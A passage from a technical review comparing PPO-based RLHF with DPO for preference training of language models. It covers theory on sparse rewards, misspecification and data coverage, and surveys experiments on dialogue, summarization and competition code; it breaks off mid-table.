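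But DPO could search for weights that differ from $r_{\text{dense}}$ in only a few places. Its penalty would be $\gamma\sum_j|w_j-r_{\text{dense},j}|$ instead of $\gamma\sum_j|w_j|$. In this task a developer could work out $r_{\text{dense}}$ from the features and the reference model before collecting any comparisons. DPO would then solve the same problem as the penalized reward model, with the same error. Shi and colleagues get their reward-model bounds by analysing penalties on the distance from a known vector, so they already prove the lemmas this would need, but they don't apply those lemmas to DPO.

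This fix is hard to apply to a real language model. Calculating the soft value requires knowing how later tokens will affect the reward, which is known in advance in the two-token task but would otherwise have to be learned from comparisons. A team that knew this well enough to correct DPO's penalty would already have most of a reward model. The theorem does show a real inconvenience of DPO, because a simple reward can require complicated token probabilities and there is no easy way to build the reward's simplicity into the training. But it doesn't show that DPO can never exploit sparsity.

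The theory also does not show that ordinary RLHF benefits from sparsity. The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues minimized the comparison loss without a sparsity penalty, as is still usual. For such a model, the theory gives the same order of error as for DPO, $d/n$. Training a large network may favour simple rewards even without a penalty, but neither paper demonstrates this, and the gains that Yao and colleagues got from adding one suggest that ordinary training misses some of the benefit.

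### A test on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward learning on a real language model, GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They then trained one version as an ordinary reward model with a scalar head and another with DPO, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. They did this separately for judgements of which response was better and which was safer, with three random seeds each.

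The ordinary reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of judgement as the number of comparisons fell. Both got at least 85% of their training comparisons right, so a failure to fit the data doesn't fully explain DPO's weaker result. These dataset sizes are much closer to what a small team might collect than the millions of comparisons in the theorem.

However, the experiment doesn't test the theorem's explanation. Shi and colleagues describe no sparsity penalty and didn't vary how many features the reward depended on. They mostly used the same training settings for both versions and say they didn't tune them extensively, and a setting that suits a scalar head may not suit DPO. In one case, they trained the reward model for safety judgements on all 9,000 comparisons for six passes over the data instead of three.

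Another possible explanation is that explicit reward models generalize better to reworded responses, as Razin and colleagues found. This advantage would also be largest when comparisons are scarce, however many features the reward depends on. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could label the same responses with artificial rewards that depend on different numbers of features. If sparsity is the cause, the gap between DPO and the reward model should close as that number grows.

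## When the model is too limited or the data miss the good responses

More comparisons average out noisy labels, but two problems remain even with unlimited data. A network may have no parameter setting that represents the right reward or policy (misspecification). The comparisons may also leave out the responses that a good policy would give.

Misspecification is hard to avoid in a language model because the model has far more possible responses than parameters, so it can't set the probability of each one separately. DPO's derivation doesn't account for this limit.

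### Four cases with unlimited comparisons

Shi and colleagues show that which method gives the better policy depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy network can represent the best policy. They assume that both methods have unlimited comparisons and optimize perfectly.

| Reward model | Policy network | Result on the shared objective |
|---|---|---|
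| Adequate | Adequate | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| Adequate | Too limited | RLHF is at least as good, and better in some tasks |
| Too limited | Adequate | DPO is at least as good, and better in some tasks |
| Too limited | Too limited | Either may win |

A task with three responses shows how a limited policy can hold DPO back. Responses A and B have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a third of the probability. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. A positive $\theta$ favours A over B, and a negative one does the reverse. Any nonzero $\theta$ makes C less likely, but no setting makes both A and B more likely relative to C.

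With an accurate reward model and $\beta=0.1$, RLHF moves $\theta$ far in one direction. The policy then outputs A (or B) almost every time and C less than 0.01% of the time, and it scores 0.89 on the shared objective. A policy without the restriction could split its output between A and B and score 0.96.

DPO stays at the reference policy and scores 0.67. Comparisons of A with C push $\theta$ up, comparisons of B with C push it down by the same amount, and comparisons of A with B cancel out because each wins equally often. The DPO loss is therefore lowest at $\theta=0$, regardless of the reward size or $\beta$. RLHF does better than DPO only when $\beta$ is below about a third. Above that, the KL penalty outweighs the benefit of avoiding C, and RLHF's best policy is also the reference policy.

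The result reverses if the reward model is restricted instead of the policy. Suppose the reward model must give A, B and C the scores $w$, $-w$ and 0, while the policy can take any form. The comparisons cancel again, so the reward model learns $w=0$ and gives every response the same score. Reinforcement learning then can't improve the policy, while DPO fits the comparisons exactly and scores 0.96.

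If the reward model and the policy have the same restriction, RLHF and DPO end with the same policy. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both in this situation, because it fits comparisons of responses that the current policy produces. But when only the policy is too limited, online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO on some tasks.

Nobody can check directly which case applies to a real language model, because the true reward is unknown. Shi and colleagues argue that policies are more likely to be too limited than reward models of the same size, because a policy's token probabilities must combine the reward with the reference model's likely continuations. However, developers often use a reward model smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy was about 30 times the size of its reward model, which could favour DPO if the reward model is too limited.

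Shi and colleagues also tested the four cases on GPT-2-large, using a harmlessness classifier's score as the true reward. They used the classifier itself as the adequate reward model and made a limited one by training only the last block and the scalar head. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks.

As the theory predicts, RLHF did better when only the policy was limited, and DPO did better when only the reward model was. With both limited, RLHF did worse than DPO, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially weak reward model. With neither limited, RLHF gained a clear advantage as they scaled the rewards up from 0.4 to 4, because online DPO approximates the shared objective less well when rewards are large.

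These runs are weak evidence about ordinary DPO or PPO. The DPO runs used fresh pairs and the exact preference probabilities implied by the true reward, so when the reward model was limited, DPO had much better information than RLHF. In practice, people would have to label those pairs. The RLHF runs replaced PPO with a simpler method that had no critic and made the gaps between implicit rewards match the gaps between reward-model scores.

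### When DPO lowers the average reward

DPO did no harm in the example with A, B and C, but it can also leave a policy worse than it started. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that with unlimited comparisons DPO minimizes

$$\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(y\succ y')\,\|\,P_\theta(y\succ y')\big)$$

where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons of a pair, $P^*$ is the true preference probability and $P_\theta$ is the probability implied by the policy. If some policy matches every true preference, DPO finds it. If none does, DPO has to compromise, and pairs with more comparisons count for more.

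Their example uses the same one-parameter policy but gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The outcome depends on which pairs the labellers compared. The exact results for $\beta=1$ are as follows.

| Training | $\theta$ | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons A with C | 1.0 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
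| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons A with B | −0.5 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.0 | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.42 |

When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C. But this policy can favour A over C only by making B, the best response, less likely. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the labels are already correct. RLHF with an accurate reward can't lower the average reward below the reference policy's, since it could always stay at the reference policy and incur no KL penalty.

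The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)+\delta_w-\hat r(x,y_l)-\delta_l\big)$$

Without a restriction, these numbers could fit all the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. So a penalty pushes them towards adjustments that leave RLHF's best policy unchanged, at least for small moves from the reference model. In the example, such adjustments raise or lower A and B by the same amount. Setting $\theta=-0.5$ and raising A and B by 1.5 reproduces all three true reward gaps, so the policy no longer depends on which pair has the most comparisons. The dataset still needs some comparisons of the other pairs, because if it compared only A with C, every $\theta$ would fit equally well.

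At $\beta=1$, AuxDPO moves $\theta$ in the right direction but only half as far as RLHF does. The derivation assumes that $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy near the reference model. At $\beta=10$, both methods give a $\theta$ of about −0.05.

Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the UltraFeedback chat comparisons and tested it on MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question. The model scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training comparisons came from MMLU-Pro, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The experiment didn't include RLHF, so it doesn't show how far AuxDPO closes the gap between DPO and RLHF.

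### If judging is simpler than writing

A policy and a reward model often start from the same network, so they may be about equally capable. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that two-stage RLHF has no benefit over DPO if the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can represent exactly the same set of reward functions. Both methods then minimize the same loss over the same set, so they learn the same reward. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that matches this reward, and DPO has already found it.

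The theorem holds for any number of comparisons and any choice of pairs, but it assumes that every stage finds the exact optimum. With a reference model, it also assumes that the policy network can represent the solution.

Swamy and colleagues make a related point. A reward model is computed from the comparisons and the starting network, and the policy generates its own rollouts, so scoring 200,000 rollouts adds no information about human preferences beyond what those two sources already contained. A learner could still make better use of the same information in a different form.

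The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* suggest that this happens. They used Pythia models, the Reddit summarization data and the DPO loss throughout. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. For online DPO, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked 25 fresh responses to each prompt, and the policy trained on the best and worst of them. The scores are the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones.

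| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO after fine-tuning | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With no new human labels and the same number of updates, online DPO led offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes, but it needed 25 rollouts per prompt. This is good evidence that a separate reward model can get more out of a fixed set of comparisons. PPO and a critic can't explain the gain, because neither was used.

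One possible explanation is that fresh responses make optimization easier even if they contain no new information, much as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier. But nearly tripling the online data with extra prompts raised the win rates by only about half a percentage point. Another possible explanation is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. But when all the compared responses came from the fine-tuned model, with GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO still raised the 1.4-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

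The tests didn't rule out that reward models generalize better than DPO's implicit reward. On held-out comparisons, the separate reward model gave the correct label a higher probability than DPO's did (for the smaller model, 0.593 versus 0.526), and it was better at choosing the best of many fresh responses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* treats this difference as still needing an explanation, because both networks started from the same point and were trained on the same data.

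The preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so a reward model may learn a simple, roughly correct reward from fairly few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. The sparse-reward theorem describes one artificial case of this idea.

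In support of this, reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were about equally good at picking the best of several summaries, while larger policies wrote better ones. The gain from online training also nearly disappeared in two tasks designed to make judging about as hard as writing. In one, summaries were two words long, and online training raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other, the reward was based on how many words of a summary appeared in the same order in a hidden human-written one. Judging then required knowing the hidden text, and a model that knew the text could copy it. Online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

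Both results have other plausible explanations. A reward model that never sees the hidden summary will probably be poor, and online training against a poor reward model should help little under almost any theory. Two-word summaries give DPO fewer token choices to get wrong, which reduces several possible disadvantages of an implicit reward.

In the route-finding experiment by Razin and colleagues, implicit reward models judged routes well even though they couldn't generate one, which is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The implicit reward also depends on particular tokens. That would also explain why explicit reward models rank new summaries better, and it would apply even where writing is no harder than judging.

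### Responses that nobody compared

A fixed dataset provides little direct information about responses that aren't in it. Coverage is the extent to which the data include the responses a good policy would give. DPO depends heavily on coverage because its loss measures the policy's distance from the reference model only on the compared responses.

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, with the reference model giving A and B a probability of 49.5% each and C 1%. If labellers compare only A with B and prefer A 73% of the time, the two policies below fit those labels equally well when $\beta=1$.

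| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays close | 72.4% | 26.6% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Moves to C | 0.73% | 0.27% | 99% | 4.5 |

Both policies make A 2.7 times as likely as B, so their DPO losses are identical, even though the second policy gives C, a response that nobody judged, 99% of the time. The loss doesn't specifically favour C, but likelihood displacement could move probability to it.

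PPO would sample C as soon as it became common. Each time, the KL penalty would be about 4.6 points, so C would need a much higher reward-model score than A or B to remain common. Rollouts are useful here even without new human labels, because they show which responses the policy now produces and how large the KL penalty is for each. They don't correct the reward model's score for C, so over-optimization remains possible.

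Song and colleagues turned this into a theorem in 2024. As *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* recounts, they proved that DPO needs the data to cover every response the policy could generate, while methods that sample from the policy can manage with less. One version of the condition requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every response and every policy the network can represent. If the reference model gives a response a probability of one in a million and some policy could give it every time, $C$ must be at least a million. Long responses would make it astronomically large.

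Gopalan and colleagues use the example in which DPO lowered the average reward to show that DPO can fail through misspecification alone, even with good coverage. The reference model in that example gave all three responses equal probability, so $C$ was only 3. They also question how often poor coverage causes the failure that Song and colleagues describe, since DPO might not choose the bad policy in that proof.

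A direct remedy for poor coverage is to measure the KL divergence on fresh responses and add it to the DPO loss. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that in earlier experiments this narrowed the gap to online methods but didn't close it, so poor coverage is probably only part of the reason online training does better.

### When no response succeeds

When success is rare, the good responses are missing from the rollouts as well as the dataset, which is an extreme form of poor coverage. GRPO then has only groups with equal rewards, which provide no signal. PPO has no signal either, because a critic trained only on failures predicts failure, and the reward matches that prediction.

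Comparing two failures doesn't help if labellers care only about success, because their choice is then random. If they choose the neater or more confident failure, both DPO and a reward model learn to prefer neatness or confidence. Comparing two failures helps only when the preferred one is closer to a solution, for example because it gets the first half of a proof right.

When one response in 1,000 succeeds, 10,000 randomly drawn pairs include about 20 that compare a success with a failure. DPO has to learn from those 20 pairs. PPO could generate 200,000 rollouts containing about 200 successes, but it can learn from them only if its scorer recognizes success, as a program that runs tests can. A reward model trained on the same 10,000 pairs also has only about 20 informative ones to learn from, so it may well miss the successes that PPO finds. At a success rate of one in a million, even 200,000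 rollouts have only an 18% chance of including a success.

The KL penalty also limits how much training can raise a low success rate. With a pass-or-fail reward and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This raises a success rate of one in 1,000 to 96%, but a rate of one in a million to only 2%. Even a perfect optimizer would stop at that 2% unless developers lowered $\beta$ or started from a better reference model.

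Exploration bonuses reward the policy for trying responses unlike those it usually gives. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO; Xie et al., 2025) adds such a bonus to online DPO through a loss term that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference model, which pushes the policy towards less familiar ones. This can help the policy find a success sooner, but the bonus doesn't depend on how close an unfamiliar failure is to success. With so many possible responses, novelty alone is a poor guide unless the network can generalize from what it has already tried.

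Starting with easier tasks raises the success rate directly. If a problem takes ten steps and the policy has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,024 attempts, and a batch of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of containing a success. If developers supply the first five steps, the policy succeeds about once in 32 attempts, and the batch has an 87% chance of containing a success. If practice on these shorter problems then raises the accuracy of every step to 80%, the policy would solve the full problem 11% of the time, which is often enough for ordinary training to continue.

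With demonstrations, the model doesn't have to find a success itself, because a person or a stronger model supplies one. A fixed dataset can then be better than rollouts, since DPO can compare a demonstration with a failure even if its own policy would never have found the solution, while PPO can't learn from a success until it samples one. But the DPO loss can fall because the failure becomes less likely, without success becoming more likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations raises their probability directly, so it is a safer first step for either method.

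## Experiments that compare PPO with DPO

An experiment can't match PPO and ordinary DPO on every resource, because only PPO uses rollouts. If both get the same compute budget, DPO has some left over, which researchers can use for a longer hyperparameter search. Most studies give both methods the same number of preference comparisons. These studies show which method makes better use of human labels, but not which needs fewer resources overall.

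Tuning affects the results too, because PPO has many settings and poor choices can leave the policy worse than before training. Recent experiments often replace PPO with a critic-free method, or ordinary DPO with online DPO, so readers can't tell from the names "PPO" and "DPO" alone which methods were compared.

### Recent comparisons

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems whose answers a program can check. All trained Qwen 2.5 models with the same data and learning-rate schedule. The online method, SGRPO, is a version of GRPO and has no critic. It generated four responses per problem during training, while DPO used pairs of responses that the models had produced beforehand.

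The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 58.0% accuracy with SGRPO, 54.4% with supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% with DPO. The 0.5-billion-parameter model did slightly better with DPO (34.0%) than with SGRPO (32.5%). Li also trained the larger model with 20 versions of the DPO loss, five times each, and none was significantly better than the original. The best averaged 53.9%, so a different loss would probably not have matched SGRPO.

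That gap may have more to do with format than with reasoning. The main scoring method counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% by this method and 62.9% when the scoring accepted other formats. On MATH, a harder problem set that the models hadn't trained on, five methods finished within 0.54 points of each other and SGRPO came fourth. Li reports no SGRPO results for the two larger models, so its lead may not hold at larger sizes. The ranking of the offline methods did change with size. DPO was 5 points behind supervised fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters and 7 points ahead at 7 billion.

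Li's reinforcement learning runs used two GPUs and the others used one. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, instead gave each of 17 algorithms a fixed compute budget, which included the search for good settings. They tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm, and the study took more than 3,500 training runs. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that wrote summaries of Reddit posts or answered questions from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reward came from a learned reward model of the same size or, for some of the summaries, from a rule based on word overlap and length.

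The best algorithms included DPO, IPO, GRPO, REINFORCE with a baseline, and a method that imitates the best of several responses, but not PPO. This is evidence that PPO's critic and clipping aren't worth using on short responses with graded rewards. Because this version of DPO was online, the result doesn't show that a fixed set of comparisons is enough.

The ranking is also imprecise. A larger Gemma model judged 200 pairs of responses for each algorithm and was right about 70% of the time. If its errors favour neither side, a true win rate of 80% is measured as 62%, and a true win rate of 70% as 58%. A real difference of 10 points therefore shrinks to 4, which is about the size of the sampling error with 200 prompts.

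*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a variant of PPO without a critic did better than baselines built on DPO in AppWorld, where a model carries out users' requests by operating simulated apps. The reward was the share of a task's tests that the agent passed. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't need a critic to beat DPO on long tasks, at least when the reward gives partial credit.

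Unlike these experiments, *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) gives online and offline DPO the same number of new labels, though for a model that predicts protein structures. Each label came from an oracle, a check that scores a proposed structure, and each version of DPO could use it 100, 500 or 1,000 times. In the average of five runs on one protein, the two versions scored about the same with 100 checks. With 1,000, online DPO reached a similarity score of 0.708, where 1 is a perfect match. Offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget.

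Offline DPO's extra labels were apparently wasted because they were for structures that the model no longer produced as it improved. The same could happen with language models, although this evidence comes from only one protein. Neither method in the comparison used a critic, so fresh sampling can improve the use of labels without one.

### The early results for DPO

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they used the same preference comparisons for both methods and found that DPO matched or beat PPO. In one test, GPT-2-large wrote film reviews and a classifier scored how positive they were. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO could use the classifier's true scores. A better reward model couldn't have helped PPO when it had the true scores, so the difference must have come from how well each method optimized the policy.

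Rafailov and colleagues also trained a 6-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summarization data. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's did about 57% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. The researchers said they had barely tuned DPO's $\beta$. These tasks have short responses and graded rewards, so they provide little evidence about long responses or rare successes.

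A larger project in 2024, Tulu 2.5, compared the effects of the algorithm, the data and the reward model. Spangher and colleagues summarize its result as a slight advantage for PPO on several benchmarks and criticize its limited search over settings. PPO outperformed DPO by at most 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general tasks. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, so the choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

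The project tested 14 preference datasets, and the best was a varied synthetic one whose labels rated several aspects of each response. The accuracy of the preference labels mattered more than the quality of the responses. Larger reward models helped less consistently. According to Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post from the time, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model with a 13-billion-parameter policy improved some benchmark results but not others. The post also describes the PPO models as very wordy, despite their high scores on a benchmark that corrects for length.

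### Dialogue with the same comparisons

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why DPO led many academic benchmarks while products such as ChatGPT used PPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has about 170,000 comparisons. Besides PPO and DPO, they tested iterative DPO, a form of online DPO, using a reward model to label the comparisons. The scores below come from a separate reward model that none of the methods used in training.

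| Method | Fresh responses | Reward model | Critic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | No | 0.532 |
| DPO | No | No | No | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | Yes | No | 0.678 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.718 |

Adding fresh responses and a reward model to DPO closed 0.067 of its 0.107 gap to PPO, or about 63%. The rest isn't necessarily due to the critic, because PPO also samples new responses much more often than iterative DPO and uses a different loss. Xu and colleagues also set $\lambda=1$, the setting at which PPO relies least on its critic.

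The differences were smaller with other judges. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to the dataset's chosen responses 57% of the time, compared with 55% for both DPO and iterative DPO. In direct comparisons on 100 prompts, it preferred PPO to DPO 42 times, DPO to PPO 30 times, and rated the rest as ties. Human judges favoured PPO by 45% to 29%. PPO was ahead in every comparison, but a lead of 12 in 100 could easily be due to chance.

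Training on only the basic helpfulness comparisons, one part of the data, reduced PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544, which left DPO barely better than supervised fine-tuning. PPO still scored higher than DPO with fewer comparisons, but the smaller set also covered fewer kinds of request, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of data quantity and variety.

Results on a second dataset, SafeRLHF, show how much DPO depends on what its comparisons cover. The starting model, trained on general instructions, wrote responses unlike those in the dataset. For each kind of training, the table shows the percentage of responses that an automatic evaluator judged safe and a helpfulness score relative to an existing model.

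| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Removing the pairs of safe responses made DPO safer with fewer comparisons, as in the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues. But it also removed most of the information about helpfulness, and the helpfulness score fell sharply. PPO reached a safety rate of 99.5% from the original starting model with all the data. When Xu and colleagues filtered its data in the same way, the rate stayed above 92%.

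They also tested poor coverage in a small artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that appeared in none of the preference pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some of the missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy from favouring them.

### Competition code

On hard programming problems, a model receives a reward only after finishing a program, and it rarely succeeds. Xu and colleagues tested PPO and DPO under these conditions on APPS and CodeContests, two collections of competition problems. On APPS, PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, they sampled five programs per problem from the starting model and ran the tests to find which were correct. If all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response.

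The results below are for Code Llama with 34 billion parameters. On APPS, the percentages are shares of problems solved within five attempts. On CodeContests, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that did well on the public tests.

| Problems | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, interview | 10.1% | 9.3% | 18.0% |
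| APPS, competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO more than doubled the success rate on the hardest APPS problems, while iterative DPO made the model slightly worse. Both methods used tests to judge the programs, so PPO's lead can't come from a reward model that generalizes better. The critic again used $\lambda=1$.

Ordinary DPO did even worse. After training on correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests dataset, the model produced meaningless code and solved no problems. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause. DPO's results also depend heavily on the starting model. On APPS with a 13-billion-parameter model, DPO averaged 12.8% when it started from a fine-tuned model and 0.24% from the pre-trained one, while PPO scored 15.1% and 13.8%, respectively.

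PPO and DPO used different numbers of rollouts. PPO trained for 16 epochs, which means at least 16 new programs per problem if each epoch covered every problem. DPO trained for one epoch on the code because its performance deteriorated, so more training on the same pairs wouldn't have helped, but training on new programs might have.

PPO's advantage also depended on model size. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 29.4% of the introductory problems with PPO and 30.0% with supervised fine-tuning. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 36.4% and 33.7%, respectively. Rare success can't fully explain why PPO failed to improve the smaller model, because that model already solved nearly a third of the introductory problems before PPO began.

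### The settings that made PPO work

PPO's first version on these tasks was much worse. Xu and colleagues started with batches of 64 and added three changes one after another.

| Version | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests, any of 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
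| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Advantage normalization subtracts the average advantage in a batch from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation, so the scale of the advantages doesn't depend on whether a correct program earns 10 points or 1. This change alone more than doubled PPO's success rate on introductory problems, but the result only matched the fine-tuned model's.

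Larger batches helped most on the problems with the lowest success rates. The relative increase in success rate was 11% on introductory problems, 28% on interview problems and 63% on competition problems. This may be because a larger batch is more likely to contain a correct program for a hard problem, but the experiment didn't test this.

The third change lets the reference model slowly follow the policy by repeatedly replacing the reference model's parameters with a weighted average of their old values and the current policy's parameters. The KL penalty then limits how quickly the policy moves rather than how far it moves in total. This lets PPO move further from the original model, but PPO no longer optimizes the same objective as DPO with a fixed reference.

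The first, untuned version of PPO scored 18.0% on introductory coding problems, while iterative DPO scored 34.2%. PPO's advantage on code therefore depends on tuning, but on dialogue even the untuned version scored higher than DPO, at 0.706 to 0.611. Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less. They tried several batch sizes and three values of $\beta$, which moved its dialogue score only between 0.597 and 0.611. The safety results suggest that better preference pairs might have helped DPO more than better settings.

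### The LeetCode experiment and the missing critic

*Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)* attributes DPO's weakness to its lack of a critic. Its experiments used 1,200 LeetCode problems for training and 474 later ones for testing. GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and other models wrote the responses, and LeetCode's judge labelled them, which gave 30,000 training pairs. The paper compares DPO and PPO by training the same fine-tuned model, which initially scored 21.2%, on different shares of those pairs.

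| Share of the pairs | Number of pairs | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,000 | 21.4% | 22.6% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 12,000 | 22.8% | 23.2% | 0.4 |
| 60% | 18,000 | 22.6% | 24.2% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 24,000 | 21.5% | 25.1% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 30,000 | 19.8% | 25.8% | 6.0 |

PPO outperformed DPO at every size, so on these data it learned more from the same comparisons. The small leads could be noise, since scores on the 474-problem test have a standard error of up to about 1.9 points. The post doesn't name the base model, describe the tuning or report how many rollouts PPO used. The 30,000 pairs came from 1,200 problems, an average of 25 per problem, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

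DPO's performance peaked at 12,000 pairs and ended below that of the model it started from. The post explains DPO's results by treating it as a form of REINFORCE, whose gradients are noisy without a critic. That doesn't fit the decline, because noisy gradients should have led to slow improvement as the number of pairs grew. Overfitting or likelihood displacement could have caused the decline, as could poor coverage, since other models wrote the training responses.

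The comparison with REINFORCE is also misleading, because a critic reduces the noise that comes from sampling responses, and ordinary DPO doesn't sample any. Developers can calculate the exact gradient of its loss for any pair from the probabilities of the two known responses. A critic can't reduce the remaining noise, which comes from which pairs the dataset contains and how people labelled them.

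The larger datasets probably improved PPO's results mainly through the reward model, assuming PPO learned its reward from the pairs. A random fifth of the pairs still includes almost every problem, so PPO probably had nearly the same prompts each time. Every PPO run used a critic, so the steady improvement doesn't show that the critic helped either.

To measure the critic's effect, the experiment would need a run with the same reward model and rollouts but no critic. In the closest existing tests, Ahmadian and colleagues found that critic-free methods beat PPO, while Wei and colleagues found that a critic reduced the number of rollouts needed on long tasks. Neither result supports the idea that DPO needs more labels because it lacks a critic.

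A smaller experiment in the post is better evidence about how DPO uses a preference pair. The model trained on only the two answers about the volume of a box. The probabilities of both answers fell, but this likelihood displacement was benign, because even after 3,100 steps the model still gave the correct volume in slightly different words.

### Rare rewards and unequal information

PPO can also do much worse than DPO when rewards are rare. A student project trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. The player had to find ingredients and prepare a meal, and only commands on the path to winning earned points. On 500 new games, the model won 37% with supervised fine-tuning, 6% with DPO and none with PPO. PPO reduced the average score from 1.13 to 0.43.

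But each of DPO's pairs contained the correct next command, taken from the game's built-in solution, and a random wrong one, while PPO had to discover the correct commands by playing. The students reported no repeated runs and thought PPO might need orders of magnitude more steps. Their result mostly shows the value of demonstrations, especially since supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions did far better than DPO.

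None of these experiments varies reward sparsity while giving PPO and DPO equal numbers of comparisons and equal compute. Shi and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but not the number of features that mattered. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) comes closer because it varies how rare success is, but it doesn't include DPO. Its hardest test rewards a model only for getting every token right in a sequence of 7 to 10 tokens. With two possible tokens, random guessing succeeds once in 128 attempts at length 7 and once in 1,024 at length 10. The test gave the methods either equal numbers of prompts or equal numbers of interactions. PPO and GRPO both made progress on the shorter sequences and got much worse as the length increased.

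| Study | Budget held equal | Kind of sparsity | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, GSM8K | Neither rollouts nor compute; same training problems | Terminal reward | Critic-free method at 1.5 billion parameters, DPO at 0.5 billion |
| Spangher and colleagues | Compute | Terminal reward, graded | Online DPO over PPO |
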